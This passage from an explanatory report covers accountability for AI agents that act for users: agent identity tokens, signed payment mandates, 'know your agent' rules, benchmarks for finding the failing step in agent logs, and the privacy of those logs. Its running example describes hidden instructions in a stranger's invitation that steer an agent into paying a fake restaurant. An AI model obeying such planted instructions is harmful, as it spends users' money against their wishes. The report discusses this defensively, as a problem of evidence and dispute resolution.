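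These methods can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A dishonest provider could record a false instruction and link it correctly. It would find it harder to fake a log that the operating system keeps, such as the trail of private data in AOHP, the modified Android from Zhao and colleagues. On an ordinary Android phone, however, Google would then hold the main evidence in disputes about its own assistant, Gemini. Signed records from the restaurant and the bank would be a useful check.

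### Giving the agent its own identity

The booking app's log would be more useful if the agent didn't appear as the user. Existing login standards already provide most of the steps:

1. The agent gets its own credential, which consists of an identifier and a cryptographic key tied to the user it works for.
2. The user signs in to the booking service and chooses what to allow. The service issues a token, which might state that this agent may change Thursday's booking and spend up to €50 before midnight. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for connecting online accounts, covers the basic process, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows such detailed limits.
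3. The agent presents the token with each request. Anyone who copies an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, so it doesn't prove who made the request. Another extension, DPoP, also requires proof that the sender holds the right key.
4. If the agent asks a second agent to find a restaurant, it passes on narrower authority, such as permission to search but not to pay.
5. The user can revoke the token, and it expires at midnight anyway. The short lifetime matters because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the user has revoked it.

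The fourth step is the least developed. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can support one party acting for another, but identity and limits may be lost when one agent delegates to a second, which then calls a third. The Transaction Tokens specification is designed to carry the original authorisation through the whole chain.

Tokens also don't help with screen automation, because a simulated tap doesn't carry one. NIST considers consumer agents a harder case than workplace agents, because a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may mistake the agent for a person.

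### What is final and what is still a draft

On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines cover tokens in general and are not a standard for agents.

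NIST's work on agent identity is at a much earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In mid-November, the project's web page (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*) still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", and a draft project description was yet to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) NIST also published design principles in October, but only as a blog post (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

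Industry groups have moved a little faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March, but it is voluntary guidance. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards, has a working group on how users delegate actions to agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. NIST says FIDO's work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is in its early phases. The start-up can therefore use OAuth now, but it will have to design much of the rest itself or wait for standards.

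### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have gone further, perhaps because banks and card networks already need evidence to settle disputes every day. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's wishes in signed documents called mandates. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what to buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how to pay for it.

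Both begin as "open" mandates that state the user's conditions. For the dinner, these might be a table for five on Friday 11 December, for no more than €250 on a particular card. Once the agent has found a table and the restaurant has finalised the order, the mandates become "closed", tied to that order and its exact price. The user can authorise the closed version, or the agent can if the user isn't there. Version 0.2 of AP2 added support for payments with no human present.

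In a dispute, the bank can compare the open mandate with the closed one. If the date is 11 December in the open mandate and 18 December in the closed one, the agent broke a clear instruction. A €600 charge from a misleading button would exceed the €250 limit, so a system that checks the mandates should reject it before any money moves.

Hidden instructions are harder to detect this way. If instructions hidden in a stranger's invitation make the agent pay €240 to a fake restaurant for a table on the right date, the payment may meet every condition the user set. The mandates would show what the user allowed but not why the agent chose that restaurant. Only a record of what the agent read could reveal the invitation's role.

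Someone also has to turn "somewhere nice" into precise conditions, and in practice that may be the agent. If the agent writes the wrong date and the user signs without noticing, the mandate becomes evidence against the user. This could realistically happen, because Hossain and colleagues found that people approve some harmful requests even when the prompts are clear. The bank should therefore see the user's original words as well as the mandate.

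Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records the user's authorisation as evidence that banks, card networks and shops can each check. The record links the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by the user's device, and states the limits on what the agent may do. Mastercard calls it a tamper-proof log, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because signatures let people detect changes but don't prevent them.

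Google and Mastercard have given both designs to FIDO, which is still developing its payment specifications. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group. Both companies have the necessary expertise, but also an interest in how banks, shops and customers divide the losses. Consumer organisations should examine any rule that treats a signed mandate as conclusive.

Different payment systems may also produce different evidence. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) identifies four major standards that appeared within a year, each for a different layer of the payment process. In April, the Chinese card network UnionPay (2026) announced its own framework after a test in which an AI assistant booked a taxi in Hong Kong.

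### Knowing which agent paid

Some schemes focus on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a key Visa provides. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from the same year, registers agents and gives them payment tokens that stand in for the customer's card number. These schemes can prove that a recognised agent made a request, which would also address Amazon's complaint that agents pose as ordinary customers. But a recognised agent can still misread a date or follow instructions in a stranger's email.

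On 24 August 2026, a state-backed payment association, guided by the People's Bank of China, introduced a "know your agent" mechanism in China's first industry guidelines for payments by AI agents. The mechanism is named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reports that the guidelines are intended to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions.

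This check can help a bank find the company behind an agent, which matters if a start-up has closed and reopened under another name. It can't show whether the customer wanted a €600 dinner. The convention is also an industry document rather than a law, so breaching it would not in itself entitle a customer to a refund. Four days after the convention's release, Caixin Global's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the financial sector to set unified rules and standards for agents, so the convention probably leaves much unsettled.

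A separate proposal, the KYAPay token, would carry both an agent's verified identity and its payment information. Thumma (2026) describes a use for it in an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit these working documents to the internet's main standards body, and they have no official standing by themselves.

### Can software find the mistake?

A long log may contain hundreds of steps, so researchers are testing whether AI models can find the one that went wrong. They mostly study systems with several components, called agents, such as a planner and a web browser. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. Agent accuracy is how often a method identifies the right component, and step accuracy is how often it identifies the exact step. Step accuracy is harder to achieve because one component may act many times.

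In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which component caused a failure and at which step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the component and 14.2% for identifying the step. The benchmark's logs record what each component produced but not what it read. Chen and colleagues later concluded that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases.

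Chen and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with full logs of 220 failed runs. Their standard method, in which an AI agent searches the log, found the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed what each component had read and information about the system's design, accuracy fell to about 54% for components and 17% for steps. Replaying parts of the run raised step accuracy slightly, to 33.3%, but the start-up can't replay a booking with a real restaurant for a night that has passed.

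In these tests, the method had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it identified the component at fault 59.1% of the time and the step 26.1% of the time. Testing without the answer is closer to a real dispute, in which the user and the start-up may disagree about what the agent should have done.

Later methods have improved on earlier ones. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step accuracy on Who&When than methods based on large language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) found that step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared. Some methods also identified the component at fault less accurately in longer logs, which is a concern for errands that cross several apps.

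Deciding which answer counts as right also involves judgement. Chen and colleagues blame the point at which failure became inevitable, so if the model picked the wrong date and a checking component should have caught it, they blame the checker. Their human experts initially disagreed in a fair number of cases. Agreement scored 0.72 on which component was to blame and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

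A court could use such software to find parts of a log worth reading, but shouldn't treat its answer as proof. Finding a faulty component also doesn't settle which company should pay. These benchmarks don't test whether a method can identify which of a start-up, a restaurant and an attacker caused an error when each holds different records.

### The log as a record of the user's life

A log detailed enough to explain the €600 payment may also contain the user's private emails, the guests' addresses and Clara's message about chemotherapy. Whoever holds the log has a detailed account of the user's day. NIST warns that logs often contain unprotected keys and tokens, which a thief could use to get into the user's accounts.

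Courts can also demand logs for unrelated reasons. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright case. OpenAI had to keep saving them until September.

Recording less would protect privacy but make errors harder to trace. When Chen and colleagues removed only what the components had read from the records, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the error fell from 30% to 19%. Hidden instructions are also most likely to be found in that content.

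A better arrangement would leave the content on the user's phone, encrypted, and give the provider only fingerprints. In a dispute, the user could produce the stranger's invitation, and a matching fingerprint would show that it was the text originally logged. The phone should add a random number to each item before computing its fingerprint, or someone could identify a short message by computing the fingerprints of likely sentences. The user could later delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain. The main drawback is that the evidence disappears if the user loses the phone and has no backup.

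With placeholders, an AOHP log can show that a payment card number went to a restaurant without containing the number. Verifiable Intent uses selective disclosure, which gives each party only the information it needs. The restaurant could see the order and the card issuer could check the payment limit without either needing to see Clara's message.

The deletion date for a log should allow for payment disputes. EU customers generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so deleting everything after a week would destroy evidence they might need. Most errands involve no payment, so the phone could keep only the entries behind each payment for that long and delete the rest much sooner. If it also tracked which data each action depended on, as information-flow control does, it could often delete Clara's message as soon as the dinner was booked.
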